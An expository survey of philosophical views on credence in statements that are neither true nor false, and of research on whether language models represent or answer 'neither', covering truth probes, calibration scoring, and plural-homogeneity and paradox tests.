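Field's paper of 2000 reaches a sum below 1 in another way. It keeps the law of excluded middle and gives up the equation. Field starts with an ordinary probability function $P$ and adds an operator $D$, meaning "it is determinate that". The credence in a statement is the probability that the statement is determinately true:

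$$Q(A) = P(DA)$$

Suppose the probability is 0.3 that Sam is determinately rich, 0.2 that he is determinately not rich, and 0.5 that he is a borderline case. The credence in "Sam is rich" is then 0.3 and the credence in "Sam is not rich" is 0.2. They sum to 0.5, and the missing 0.5 is the probability that Sam is a borderline case. "Sam is rich or he is not" still gets a credence of 1, because it is determinately true in all three cases. In place of the equation, Field has an inequality:

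$$Q(A \text{ or not-}A) \geq Q(A) + Q(\text{not-}A) - Q(A \text{ and not-}A)$$

For Sam, this means that 1 is at least 0.5. Field considers $P$ just a device for constructing $Q$, and thinks that only $Q$ describes what a person believes. To regard a statement as indeterminate is just to have credences in it and its denial that add up to less than 1. Field thinks this also explains why it seems pointless to wonder whether a borderline rich person is really rich, even for someone who accepts that the person either is or isn't.

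Under the proposal, ignorance and indeterminacy produce different patterns of confidence. Someone who doesn't know how many coins are in the Trevi Fountain can give 0.5 to "the number is even" and 0.5 to "the number is not even", which sum to 1. Someone who is certain that Harry is a borderline case of baldness gives 0 to both "Harry is bald" and "Harry is not bald".

Many cases combine ignorance with indeterminacy. Suppose the reader of the Staakess sentence thinks there is a 20% chance that both names refer to real places, and a 50% chance that the sentence is true if they do. If failed presupposition counts as indeterminacy, the reader should give 0.1 to the sentence and 0.1 to its denial. The remaining 0.8 is the probability that the sentence is neither true nor false. If Russell is right and "not" applies to the whole claim, the sentence still gets 0.1 but its denial gets 0.9.

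A language model might give "True" a probability of 0.1 for the Staakess sentence and, in a separate prompt, 0.1 for its denial. This would fit Field's pattern, but it would not show that the model treats the sentence as indeterminate. The model may be biased towards the word "False", or may put much of its probability on words other than "True" and "False".

Field discusses a similar problem for people. Someone with little evidence may have no exact credence in A, only a range from 0.2 to 0.6. The range for not-A is then 0.4 to 0.8, so the two lowest values sum to 0.6, although no indeterminacy is involved. Field answers that such lowest values can violate his inequality when applied to other pairs of statements, and that they leave out important information, such as which statements the person considers independent.

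### Other answers

**Reject both.** If someone is certain that A is indeterminate, Field's proposal gives A and not-A a credence of 0. Williams argues that anyone who believes in gaps is under pressure to agree. Let $t(A)$ be 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise, and let $b(A)$ be the credence in A. If beliefs should be as close to the truth as possible, a natural measure of inaccuracy is

$$|t(A) - b(A)|$$

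If a statement is neither true nor false (a truth-value gap), its negation isn't true either, so the most accurate credence in each is 0. Defenders of gaps can reject this measure of accuracy, but they then need another account of how truth should guide belief. Williams finds it so hard to accept zero credence in both a prediction and its negation that he recommends a theory of the open future without gaps.

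Nicholas Smith holds that statements can be true to different degrees and that a fully informed person's credence in a statement should match its degree of truth. If "Harry is bald" is half true, it and its denial each deserve a credence of 0.5. But if a conjunction takes the lower of its parts' values, as in Kleene's tables, "Harry is bald and not bald" also deserves 0.5, the same credence as the prediction that a fair coin will land heads. *Paracompleteness and credences in contradictions* considers this implausible.

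Supervaluation avoids this problem. *Degree supervaluational logic* (Williams, 2010) discusses the view that a credence should match the share of sharpenings on which a statement is true. If "Harry is bald" is true on half of them, it gets 0.5. The contradiction is true on none, so it gets 0. The view also works well for predictions. If a biased coin lands heads in 99% of the possible futures, "The coin will land heads" gets 0.99. But these credences obey the ordinary rules of probability, so the numbers alone do not distinguish a borderline case from an unknown fact.

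Bowen (2023), in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, argues that several attitudes to an indeterminate statement are reasonable. Bowen represents these attitudes with sets of probability functions, and with sets of such sets, instead of a single number. Someone whose values for "Harry is bald" ranged from 0 to 1 would not be committed to a view about his baldness, but every function in the set would still give 0 to "Harry is bald and not bald". Bowen builds on Williams's argument that no norm governs what people should believe about indeterminate statements.

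Stephen Schiffer argues that uncertainty about a coin toss and ambivalence about a borderline case are two different kinds of partial belief. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* explains the difference with two coins. If both are fair, the credence that the first will land heads and the second tails should be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Now suppose that the first coin is borderline shiny and the second is borderline old. Someone who half-believes that the first is shiny and half-believes that the second is old can reasonably half-believe that both are true, because the rule for this kind of belief takes the lower of the two values instead of multiplying them.

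MacFarlane finds the idea attractive but shows that Schiffer's rules have strange results. Suppose Tek is taller than Tim, both are borderline tall, and someone believes to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. The rules assign 0.4, the lower of the two degrees, to "Tim is tall and Tek is tall". They also assign 0.4 to "Tim is tall and Tek is not tall", even though Tek is the taller man. Schiffer also requires the degrees of a person's ordinary and ambivalent beliefs in a statement and in its denial, four numbers in all, to add up to 1, but MacFarlane constructs a case in which Schiffer's rules give a total of 0.97.

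The answers differ most clearly for a paradigm borderline case that someone is certain is indeterminate:

| View | A | not-A | A and not-A | A or not-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field (2000), with excluded middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Field's approach without excluded middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degrees of truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of sharpenings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Widest range of probabilities | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
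| Schiffer's ambivalent belief | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### An argument that the credence must be 0

Few philosophers want to reject both a statement and its denial whenever the statement is indeterminate, but Santorio and Williams show in *Indeterminacy and Triviality* that this conclusion is hard to avoid. They start from a principle called Certainty, which requires anyone certain of A to be certain that A is determinate. The principle is plausible because someone certain that Frida is tall should be willing to bet on it at any odds, and it would be strange to do so while suspecting that there is no fact about whether she is tall.

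Let $Cr(B \mid A)$ be a person's credence in B after learning A. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone who learns A is certain of A, so $Cr(A \mid A) = 1$.
2. If their new beliefs are rational, Certainty applies to them, so $Cr(DA \mid A) = 1$.
3. If learning A would make someone certain of B, their credence in B must already be at least as high as their credence in A. Therefore $Cr(DA) \geq Cr(A)$.
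4. Someone who is certain that A is indeterminate has a credence of 0 in $DA$, so their credence in A must also be 0.

The third step follows from the formula for conditional probability, $Cr(A \text{ and } B) = Cr(B \mid A) \times Cr(A)$. If $Cr(B \mid A)$ is 1, then "A and B" is as credible as A, and B is at least as credible as "A and B".

Suppose the future is indeterminate and someone wonders whether they will catch a train this afternoon. If the argument is right, they should have 0 confidence that they will catch it and, by the same steps, 0 confidence that they will miss it, which leaves them no basis for deciding whether to hurry. Santorio and Williams find the conclusion just as hard to accept for "If I roll a fair die, it will land even", and for questions about whether a future person will be the same person as oneself. Most of the philosophers they asked who believe in truth-value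 gaps also resisted the conclusion.

One response is to weaken Certainty. Someone looking at a row of roses that gradually change from red to orange might be certain that one of them is red but only almost certain that it is determinately red. But with this weaker principle, the same steps show that a statement known to be indeterminate deserves a credence close to 0, which is hardly better.

Another option is to deny that anyone can learn A without also learning that A is determinate, which would block the second step. People could then learn only determinate facts, but Andrew Bacon argues that much of what they learn from their senses and from other people is vague. A third option is to reject the usual formula for conditional probability when A may be indeterminate. Santorio and Williams consider this promising but know of no good justification for it. Anyone who wants to give an indeterminate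 prediction a credence of 0.5 has to give up one of these assumptions, and there is no agreement on which.

### Scoring confidence in statements with gaps

This dispute affects calibration measurements. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to each of ten ordinary statements, nine of which are true, and 0.5 to each of four statements that are neither true nor false. The ordinary statements add nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE), since their average confidence and the share of them that are true are both 0.9. The ECE therefore depends on how the experimenter counts the other four.

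If the experimenter leaves them out, the ECE is 0. If each counts as half true, the average confidence in that bin is 0.5 and so is the average outcome, and the ECE is again 0. If they count as not true, the average outcome is 0 and the ECE is

$$\frac{10}{14}\,|0.9 - 0.9| + \frac{4}{14}\,|0 - 0.5| \approx 0.14$$

A second model agrees with the first about the ordinary statements but gives the four gap statements a confidence of 0, as Field would if certain that they were indeterminate. These are the scores for both models:

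| The gap statements count as | ECE, first model | ECE, second model | Brier score, first model | Brier score, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Half true | 0 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Not true | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Calibration is undefined for statements that are neither true nor false until someone chooses a convention for scoring them, and which model looks better depends on that convention. Counting these statements as half true favors 50% confidence, while counting them as not true favors low confidence in both the statement and its negation. Leaving them out favors neither response, but then the test doesn't measure how a model handles them.

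Those who deny that there are truth-value gaps face other problems. If the four statements are about Staakess and similar places, Russell would mark them all false, which gives the first model an ECE of 0.14. But the test might also include the four denials of these statements, with the model giving each denial 0.5 too. Russell would mark the denials true if "not" applies to the whole claim. Half of the eight statements would then be true, and the ECE would fall to 0. If all eight instead lacked a truth value and counted as not true, the ECE would rise to 0.22.

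If the four statements are borderline cases, Williamson would say that each is either true or false, but nobody can know which. The first model's ECE would then be 0 if two of them were true, 0.07 if one or three were, and 0.14 if none or all were, and no experimenter could find out which of these values is correct.

An experimenter can avoid these conventions by offering "neither" as a third answer, but must then decide which statements to mark as neither true nor false in the answer key. Russell would object to marking the Staakess sentence that way, and Williamson would object to marking any borderline case that way.

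## Whether models have a separate internal state for "neither"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad labeled the sentence about Staakess and thousands like it "neither", and used that third label to train probes. They conclude that language models encode a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. Their probes do identify these sentences, but each sentence pairs two invented names, so the result would look the same if models encoded only that the names were unfamiliar.

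### Three assumptions about probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject three assumptions behind earlier probes. One is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line. If $K$ is the knowledge a model has gained in training and $\phi$ is a statement, this amounts to

$$P(\phi \mid K) = 1 - P(\lnot\phi \mid K)$$

and every statement has to fall on one side or the other.

They also argue that human labels are not a reliable guide to how a model itself classifies statements. If the name Bissau never appeared in a model's training data, the model may have no classification of a statement about it for the probe to detect.

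Finally, most probes read only the last token, which in "Boston is in the US." is the full stop. The sentence becomes true or false at "US", and the model may not carry that information forward to the full stop.

Their own definition of the three categories uses two thresholds, $\zeta$ and $\xi$. A statement is true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K) \geq \zeta$ and false if $P(\lnot\phi \mid K) \geq \xi$. It is neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds.

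Suppose both thresholds are 0.9. A model would then treat "the number of coins in the Trevi Fountain was even" as neither if it gave 0.5 to both the statement and its denial, although the statement has a truth value. It would also treat "Harry is bald" as neither if it followed Field and gave 0 to both the statement and its denial. The definition therefore covers both unknown and indeterminate statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad explicitly group the two when they say a good probe should withhold "true" and "false" from statements a model could not have learned and from statements that inherently lack a truth value.

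The coin example also shows that a third category is compatible with the equation above, since 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1.

### A probe with three labels

The new probe is called sAwMIL, short for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It treats each sentence as a "bag" of tokens. To build a detector for truth, the researchers tell the algorithm that every true sentence contains at least one token with the signal, without saying which, and that no other sentence contains any. Training then has three stages:

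1. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, trains on the bags. It tries to give every token in the other sentences a score of −1 or lower. For true sentences it considers only the average score. If one token in a bag of $n$ deserves +1 and the rest deserve −1, the average is $(2-n)/n$, or −0.75 for eight tokens, so the algorithm asks for no more than that.
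2. The trained classifier scores each token in the true sentences. A token gets a positive label if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that settles the truth value, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." All other tokens get a negative label.
3. A second support vector machine trains on the individual tokens with these new labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one detector for "true", one for "false" and one for "neither", then convert the three scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

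They add a method called conformal prediction to decide when the probe should commit itself. For each possible label $y$ with probability $p_y$, they calculate how badly it fits:

$$s(y) = \frac{1 - \bigl(p_y - \max_{i \neq y} p_i\bigr)}{2}$$

With probabilities of 0.7 for "true", 0.2 for "false" and 0.1 for "neither", the scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80, where a higher score means a worse fit. The researchers compare these with the scores of the correct labels on a separate set of statements. They discard a label if at most 10% of those correct labels scored as high or higher. The remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new statements resemble those in the separate set. The probe gives a verdict if exactly one label remains and abstains otherwise.

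A probe abstains when the activations do not clearly match one label, but it returns "neither" only when they match those for the statements about invented names. The 90% guarantee refers to the researchers' labels and does not show how often the probe matches the model's own verdict, so the problem with human labels is only partly solved.

### Results for 16 models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad assembled 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, including 6,252 "neither" statements such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." A program generated the names in these statements by imitating letter sequences in real names. The researchers then removed any that turned out to exist, which left 219 of 500 candidate city names. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and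 Qwen families, all released in 2024.

For comparison, they took probes trained only on true and false statements and counted a statement as "neither" whenever conformal prediction left both labels or none. These probes often classified "neither" statements as true or false with confidence. At layer 13 of Llama 3 8B, for example, a difference-of-means probe separated true from false statements about cities well, but it also confidently classified most statements about invented cities as true or false.

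The three-label probes did much better. In 46 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, sAwMIL outperformed a three-label support vector machine trained on the last token. sAwMIL also transferred better to topics it had not been trained on. In examples from Llama 3 8B, its detectors did not label openings such as "The city of Tokyo is in", whereas the difference-of-means probe often labeled them. Part of this advantage comes from sAwMIL's second stage of training, which treats those opening words as negative examples.

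The failure of the two-valued probes is weaker evidence for a third state than it may seem. A two-valued probe measures an activation's position along one line, and every activation has such a position, however much it differs from others in other directions. The probes' training does not push sentences about invented names towards the middle of that line.

### The angle between "true" and "false"

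Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the directions that their detectors found for "true" and "false". They summarised the comparison as an effective rank, which indicates how many independent directions a set of vectors spans. By the usual definition, it is

$$r = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the two directions. The result is 1 if the directions are exact opposites and 2 if they have equal length and are at right angles. It averaged 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the support vector machine. For directions of equal length that point partly away from each other, 1.93 corresponds to an angle of about 120°, compared with 180° for exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

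However, the third label could produce this angle by itself. Suppose the activations for true, false and "neither" statements form three equidistant clusters. A simple detector for "true" points from the average of the other two clusters to the true one, and a detector for "false" does the same for the false cluster. These directions are 120° apart, which gives an effective rank of 1.93. If the "neither" cluster is removed, the two detectors point in opposite directions, because every statement that is not true is then false.

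sAwMIL is more complicated than this, but it too trains each detector against all the other statements. Its effective rank is good evidence that sentences with invented names lie off the line between true and false. It is not good evidence that truth and falsehood would fail to be opposites without those sentences.

### Steering the models

To check whether the models use what the detectors read, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took the beginning of a true sentence, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation at its last token along a truth direction, once forwards and once backwards. They recorded the change $\Delta$ in the log probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. The effect specific to the correct ending is

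$$\beta = (\Delta^{+}_{\text{correct}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{correct}}) - (\Delta^{+}_{\text{random}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{random}})$$

If the forward shift raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.3 and the backward shift lowers it by 0.3, while the log probability of the random ending moves by 0.1 each way, $\beta$ is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. The researchers divided $\beta$ by the variation that their statistical model left unexplained and took the absolute value, so the result gives the size of the effect but not its sign.

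At the strongest setting, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's truth direction, 0.155 for the difference of means, and 0.411 for the truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, although the last was much worse than sAwMIL's at classifying the statements. All three directions therefore influence the models' output to some extent. A random ending is a weak control, though, because it is usually not a plausible falsehood like "Estonia". Steering that only made likely text likelier could produce a similar result.

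More importantly, the experiment steered only along directions for truth. It gives no evidence that the models use the signal for "neither".

### Unfamiliar names

The design of the datasets makes it hard to tell what that signal represents. The researchers chose cities with at least 30,000 inhabitants and removed medicines and diseases whose names did not appear in large collections of text. Every "neither" statement contains two invented names, which the researchers had checked were not real. A detector of unfamiliar names would therefore separate the "neither" statements from the rest almost perfectly. It would also transfer from cities to medicines, because the "neither" statements on all three topics contain invented names.

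This fits the study's purpose of simulating missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say further work should check whether their invented names capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. The results support the claim that models distinguish statements about things they have never read about, but not the stronger claim that models have a state for statements without a truth value.

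### Statements from fiction

Fiction can partly separate being neither true nor false from being unfamiliar, because many fictional names are familiar. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and "Snozzberry is a type of berry", from Roald Dahl. They labelled these "neither" as well, even when the statement was correct within the story. They also generated new names from the letter patterns of the fictional ones, so that odd spelling alone would not explain any difference. They tested 21 open models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters.

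In their first experiment, Dies and colleagues started with a sAwMIL probe trained to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of "neither" statements as true, retrained the probe, and applied it to true statements that it had not trained on. The classification of some statements switched from true to not true, which they call retractions, and that of others switched from not true to true, which they call expansions.

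The table gives the percentage of judgements that changed in either direction, with retractions in brackets. In the last column, the group relabelled as true consisted of random activations, which did not come from any statement.

| Topic | Invented names modelled on real ones | Invented names modelled on fiction | Fictional names | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 4.3 (0.7) | 3.3 (0.9) | 4.3 (2.1) | 2.6 (1.8) |
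| Medicines | 8.6 (2.7) | 5.4 (2.8) | 5.9 (1.7) | 4.3 (2.7) |
| Words | 15.0 (4.1) | 10.5 (4.7) | 12.3 (4.2) | 7.8 (3.9) |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements generally disturb judgements more than familiar ones. The probe results support this only weakly. When the invented names have the same letter patterns as the fictional ones, they change slightly fewer judgements on all three topics. For medicines and words, random activations cause about as many retractions as invented names do, and for cities they cause more. An earlier version of the study reported a much larger contrast, with up to 40% of judgements changing for invented words and at most 8.2% for fiction.

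These changes also take place in the probe, because retraining alters its direction $w$ and threshold $b$ but leaves the model's activation $h$ for "The city of Surat is located in India" the same. If the relabelled statements lie beyond the old boundary, the boundary has to move to include them, and some true statements near it end up on the other side. The percentages therefore depend on where the groups of activations lie and on how the probe draws its boundary.

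The retraction rate depends heavily on the probe. Relabelling the random activations as true caused retractions in 73.3% of judgements about words with a difference-of-means probe, compared with 3.9% with sAwMIL on the same models and statements. Dies and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the probe's sensitivity rather than to instability in the models.

Their second experiment did affect the models' processing, by placing 100 invented or fictional statements before a question about a true statement. The models could answer "true", "false" or "neither". After the invented statements, the typical model withdrew 51% or 53% of its earlier "true" answers about cities, depending on the kind of invented name, compared with 27% after the fictional ones. For words, the figures were 49% or 67% after invented statements and 34% after fictional ones. The difference was less clear for medicines.

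If models reacted only to a lack of truth value, invented and fictional statements should have had similar effects. Their effects differed, which suggests that familiarity matters, at least for the models' answers. But a switch from "true" to "neither" counts the same here as a switch from "true" to "false", so the result is little evidence for or against a third state. A model that has just read 100 lines about imaginary places might also reasonably treat the next question as part of the same imaginary world.

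Fiction is an imperfect test for two other reasons. "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" is correct in the cartoon, and a model may represent it as true in that setting. Fictional cities are also often in real places, such as Rhode Island, so part of the sentence is familiar to the model from outside the fiction.

Dies and colleagues also looked for patterns among the true statements that became unstable. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed themes, which the researchers merged by hand. Rare words such as "ptomaine" were a theme in 15 of the 21 models. Doubtful category claims such as "A violin is a string", which the dataset counts as true, were a theme in 12. Unfamiliar words and unclear categories both seem to make models' judgements unstable, but this exploratory analysis cannot show whether they do so through the same internal state.

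### A test with familiar words

A cleaner experiment would use familiar words, supply all the relevant facts and still leave a statement without a truth value. "Mary has stopped smoking" is suitable because a short introduction can change its status while the wording stays the same. The statement is true if, in the introduction, Mary smoked until last year and then gave up, false if she still smokes, and neither true nor false, on Strawson's view, if she has never smoked.

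The table shows when a signal for "neither" should appear under three interpretations of what it marks.

| Statement | Unfamiliar names | Missing information | No truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Riga is in Latvia." | no | no | no |
| "The number of coins in the Trevi Fountain was even." | no | yes | no |
| "The city of Reggane is in Algeria", for a model that has never met the name | yes | yes | no |
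| "Mary has stopped smoking", after a text saying that she never smoked | no | no | yes |
| "The city of Staakess is in Marbate." | yes | yes | yes |

All three interpretations predict the signal for the last statement, the kind Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used. The interpretations' predictions differ only in the middle three rows.

The simplest version of the experiment would apply a detector trained on invented names to these other statements. If it responded only to the coins, missing information would be the best explanation, but if it responded only to Mary, a lack of truth value would be more likely.

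A detector trained on invented names might miss a separate state for statements like the one about Mary's smoking. Researchers would therefore also need to train a detector on such statements and check that it does not respond to the statements about the coins. They should also include borderline cases, such as "Mary has many siblings" after a text that gives the exact number. Russell would call the smoking statement false, and Williamson would say that the siblings statement has an unknown truth value, so a detector that responded to both would be harder to explain as detecting only falsehood or only unknown truth values.

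### Sentences about the probe itself

Even a detector that passed these tests could not be right about every statement. Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* gives the example "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The probe would be wrong to output TRUE, because the score would then not be FALSE as claimed, and it would also be wrong to output FALSE, because that would make the sentence true.

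The argument follows Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language cannot fully define truth for its own sentences. It applies to any probe, however complex, if the statements the probe judges can describe the probe and its output, which English sentences easily can.

Jansma trained a probe on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using 120 labelled sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 new sentences, and its only errors were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its outputs were erratic on sentences about its own score. It classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone did not cause the erratic outputs.

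The argument would hold even if the scores had not been erratic. The model had no information about what a probe trained afterwards would output, so the sentence was about a fact the model could not determine.

Scores between 0 and 1 help with the ordinary liar sentence, "This sentence is not true," but do not solve the problem. If that sentence's score is $x$, its score should also be $1-x$, so 0.5 is consistent. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" has no consistent score. A score below 0.5 would make it true, so it should get 1, and a score of 0.5 or higher would make it false, so it should get 0.

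Adding the label "neither" also does not help, because once a probe produces an output, a sentence describing that output is either true or false. The table shows the truth values of two such sentences for each possible output.

| Probe's output | "The probe's output for this sentence is FALSE" | "The probe's output for this sentence is not TRUE" |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | false | false |
| FALSE | true | true |
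| NEITHER | false | true |

The output is wrong in every case. In the last row, "neither" is a mistake because both sentences have a truth value, unlike the liar sentence, which may not have one.

A probe can avoid the mistake by abstaining, as sAwMIL does when conformal prediction does not leave exactly one label. The sentence then goes unclassified even though it has a definite truth value. Such sentences are rare in practice, and Jansma still expects truth probes to be useful for understanding models and noticing misaligned behaviour early.

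## Whether models answer "neither" when they should

A model could have an internal signal for "neither" that never affects its answers, so the answers need to be tested separately. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) built such a test from ordinary plural sentences, using familiar words and supplying all the relevant facts.

### Three patients out of five

Suppose five patients take a drug and three of them improve. "The patients improved" does not seem true, because two did not. "The patients didn't improve" does not seem true either, because three did. Linguists call this pattern homogeneity. For a group $X$ and a property $P$ that applies to its members one by one, the usual rule is

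$$\text{the } X\ P = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every member of } X \text{ has } P \\ \text{false} & \text{if no member of } X \text{ has } P \\ \text{neither} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The negated sentence is true if no member has the property, false if every member has it, and otherwise neither. Words such as "all" remove this gap, so when only some of the patients improved, "All the patients improved" is false and "Not all the patients improved" is true.

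The dataset, HomogeneityNLI, has 100 scenarios, each about a group of four to ten members, such as five hearts on a card, three of them red. Each scenario has ten items, which differ in whether all, some or none of the members have the property, in whether the statement begins with "the", "all" or "some", and in whether it is negated. The model answers "True", "False" or "Neither". Nakshbandi and colleagues left out "Unknown" because the model is given all the facts.

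They tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the average results for mixed groups, with the patients as the example:

| Statement | Expected answer | Models gave it |
|---|---|---|
| "The patients improved." | neither | 39.9% |
| "The patients didn't improve." | neither | 8.1% |
| "All the patients improved." | false | 99.4% |
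| "Not all the patients improved." | true | 99.9% |
| "Some of the patients improved." | true | 100% |

The models were also right about 99% of the time when all or none of the members had the property, so they could clearly use the facts and the words correctly.

On average, the models answered "neither" to both the positive and the negated "the" sentence in only 5% of scenarios, ranging from 0% for Mistral to 15% for Gemma 2. They called the negated sentence false in 84% of cases. Four of the seven models most often called both sentences false. Gemma 2 answered "neither" to 84% of the positive sentences but only 21% of the negated ones. Nakshbandi and colleagues suggest that models read the negated sentence as a claim about every member, which a single counterexample refutes, while the positive sentence more readily allows for partial truth.

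A test with only two answers would have missed the problem, because the models' answers would have looked like people's. The models called neither sentence true in 61% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. In an earlier experiment that offered people only two answers, 23 of 25 adults also rejected both sentences.

### What the written reasoning shows

Nakshbandi and colleagues tried three other prompts. One stated the homogeneity rule and applied it to the patients. Another asked the model to reason in steps, first deciding whether all, some or none of the members had the property and then what the statement claimed. The last told the model to go through the members one by one before answering. These are averages over the seven models:

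| Prompt | Positive sentence "neither" | Negated sentence "neither" | Both "neither" | Both "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40% | 8% | 5% | 38% |
| With the rule | 35% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18% | 7% | 1% | 55% |
| Listing the members | 49% | 20% | 14% | 32% |

Step-by-step reasoning had the worst results, perhaps because the models often read a sentence about a group as a claim about all or none of its members. Given a scenario in which five of ten dogs barked, Mistral wrote that "The dogs barked" means that all the dogs barked, and concluded that it was false. When models called a positive sentence false, 92% of their explanations restated it with a word such as "all" or "every". For negated sentences, 48% of the explanations restated the claim with "none" or an equivalent, while others pointed to a counterexample, such as the five brown horses that contradict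 "The horses weren't brown".

The models are right to use "all" and "none" as truth conditions, since by the homogeneity rule "The dogs barked" is true only if all of them barked, and "The dogs didn't bark" is true only if none did. They depart from the rule when they then infer "false" from "not true". Writing out the word "all" encourages this inference, because it replaces a sentence that is neither true nor false in the scenario with "All the dogs barked", which is false.

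Nakshbandi and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have caused some of this, since it includes the words "all, some, or none". They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Listing the members produced the most "neither" verdicts but also new errors. On groups whose members all had or all lacked the property, accuracy fell from 100% to 79% for Llama 3.1 and from 95% to 62% for DeepSeek's 7B model.

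### Whether "false" is a mistake

Someone who rejects truth-value gaps could defend the models' verdicts. If "the patients improved" means that all of them did and "the patients didn't improve" means that none did, then both are false when three of five improved. Both can be false without a truth-value gap because the second sentence is not the exact denial of the first. Russell similarly held that "The king of France is not bald" is false on one of its two readings.

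Linguists also disagree about why people judge "The patients improved" to be neither true nor false when three of five did. Some think the sentence presupposes that either all the patients improved or none did. Others apply supervaluation to two readings, "some of the patients improved" and "all of the patients improved". Only the first is true here, so the sentence as a whole is neither. On Giorgio Magri's account, the sentence literally means "some of the patients improved", which listeners strengthen to "all", so it is literally true in this case.

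People's judgements vary too. Adults often judge both sentences neither completely true nor completely false, but some young children take "the patients" to mean "some of the patients". Speakers also tolerate exceptions and may accept "The patients improved" if nine out of ten did. The models showed some of this tolerance, calling the positive sentence true in 25% of scenarios where all but one member had the property, compared with 9% where about half did. HomogeneityNLI marks these answers wrong, although many people would give them.

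The prompt that states the rule largely avoids the dispute, because it specifies which convention to follow. With this prompt, Yi 1.5 9B judged both sentences "neither" in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%, so its earlier answers may have reflected a different convention. Llama 3.1 called both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%, even though the stated rule was that both are neither true nor false in such cases. Calling both false is a mistake on any theory of plurals. Nakshbandi and colleagues suggest that such models retain only the information that neither sentence is true.

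The researchers think the habit may come from standard datasets for training models to draw inferences. Each label in those datasets marks a statement as following from a text, contradicting it or being left open by it. None of these labels fits a statement that lacks a truth value even though the text gives all the facts. The researchers did not test this explanation. The models they studied are also small and more than two years old, so the results may not hold for the much more capable models of late 2026.

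### Contradictions and paradoxes

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) instead had Gemma 3 4B classify statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The statement that an object is at once entirely red and not red is contradictory, and "This sentence is false" is paradoxical. One underdetermined statement describes a ship as still the same ship after every plank has been replaced.

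Lee started with 17 statements, reworded each one three times, and added a similar but coherent statement for each, making 85 in total. Gemma classified 55.3% correctly. It answered "paradox" 58 times:

| Correct label | Number of statements | Gemma answered "paradox" |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 17 | 8 |
| Contradiction | 24 | 12 |
| Paradox | 32 | 31 |
| Underdetermined | 12 | 7 |

A model that always answered "paradox" would have scored 37.6%. Gemma gave the correct label to only 9 of the 36 contradictions and underdetermined cases. It usually detected that something was wrong with a statement but could not identify the problem.

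Lee also trained linear probes to separate the coherent statements from all the others, and tested them on families of statements left out of the training data. The best probe, at layer 18, had a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements scored at most 0.54, and Gemma's own answers scored 0.67 when Lee sorted them into the same two groups.

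The probe may have detected something other than coherence. Lee wrote all the coherent statements as contrasts to the problematic ones, so any other difference between the two sets could have helped the probe separate them. There were only 17 families, and Lee did not change the activations to see whether Gemma uses the information.

The two groups also don't separate statements that have a truth value from statements that lack one. "The object is entirely red and not red" is false, but the probe's labels group it with the liar sentence. Another of Lee's paradoxes describes a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. No barber from the village could do this, so the usual conclusion is that no such barber exists and the description is false. Even a perfect score on Lee's test would therefore not show that a model can tell "false" from "neither".

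### Vague statements and separate scores

There is even less evidence on borderline cases of vague words. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that language models tend to settle on one interpretation of a term that has several reasonable ones. One harm they describe is that a model forces borderline cases into a definite category, which hides from users that the cases were borderline. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to look for library books that depicted "sex acts". The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often models do this or whether they would answer "neither" if they could.

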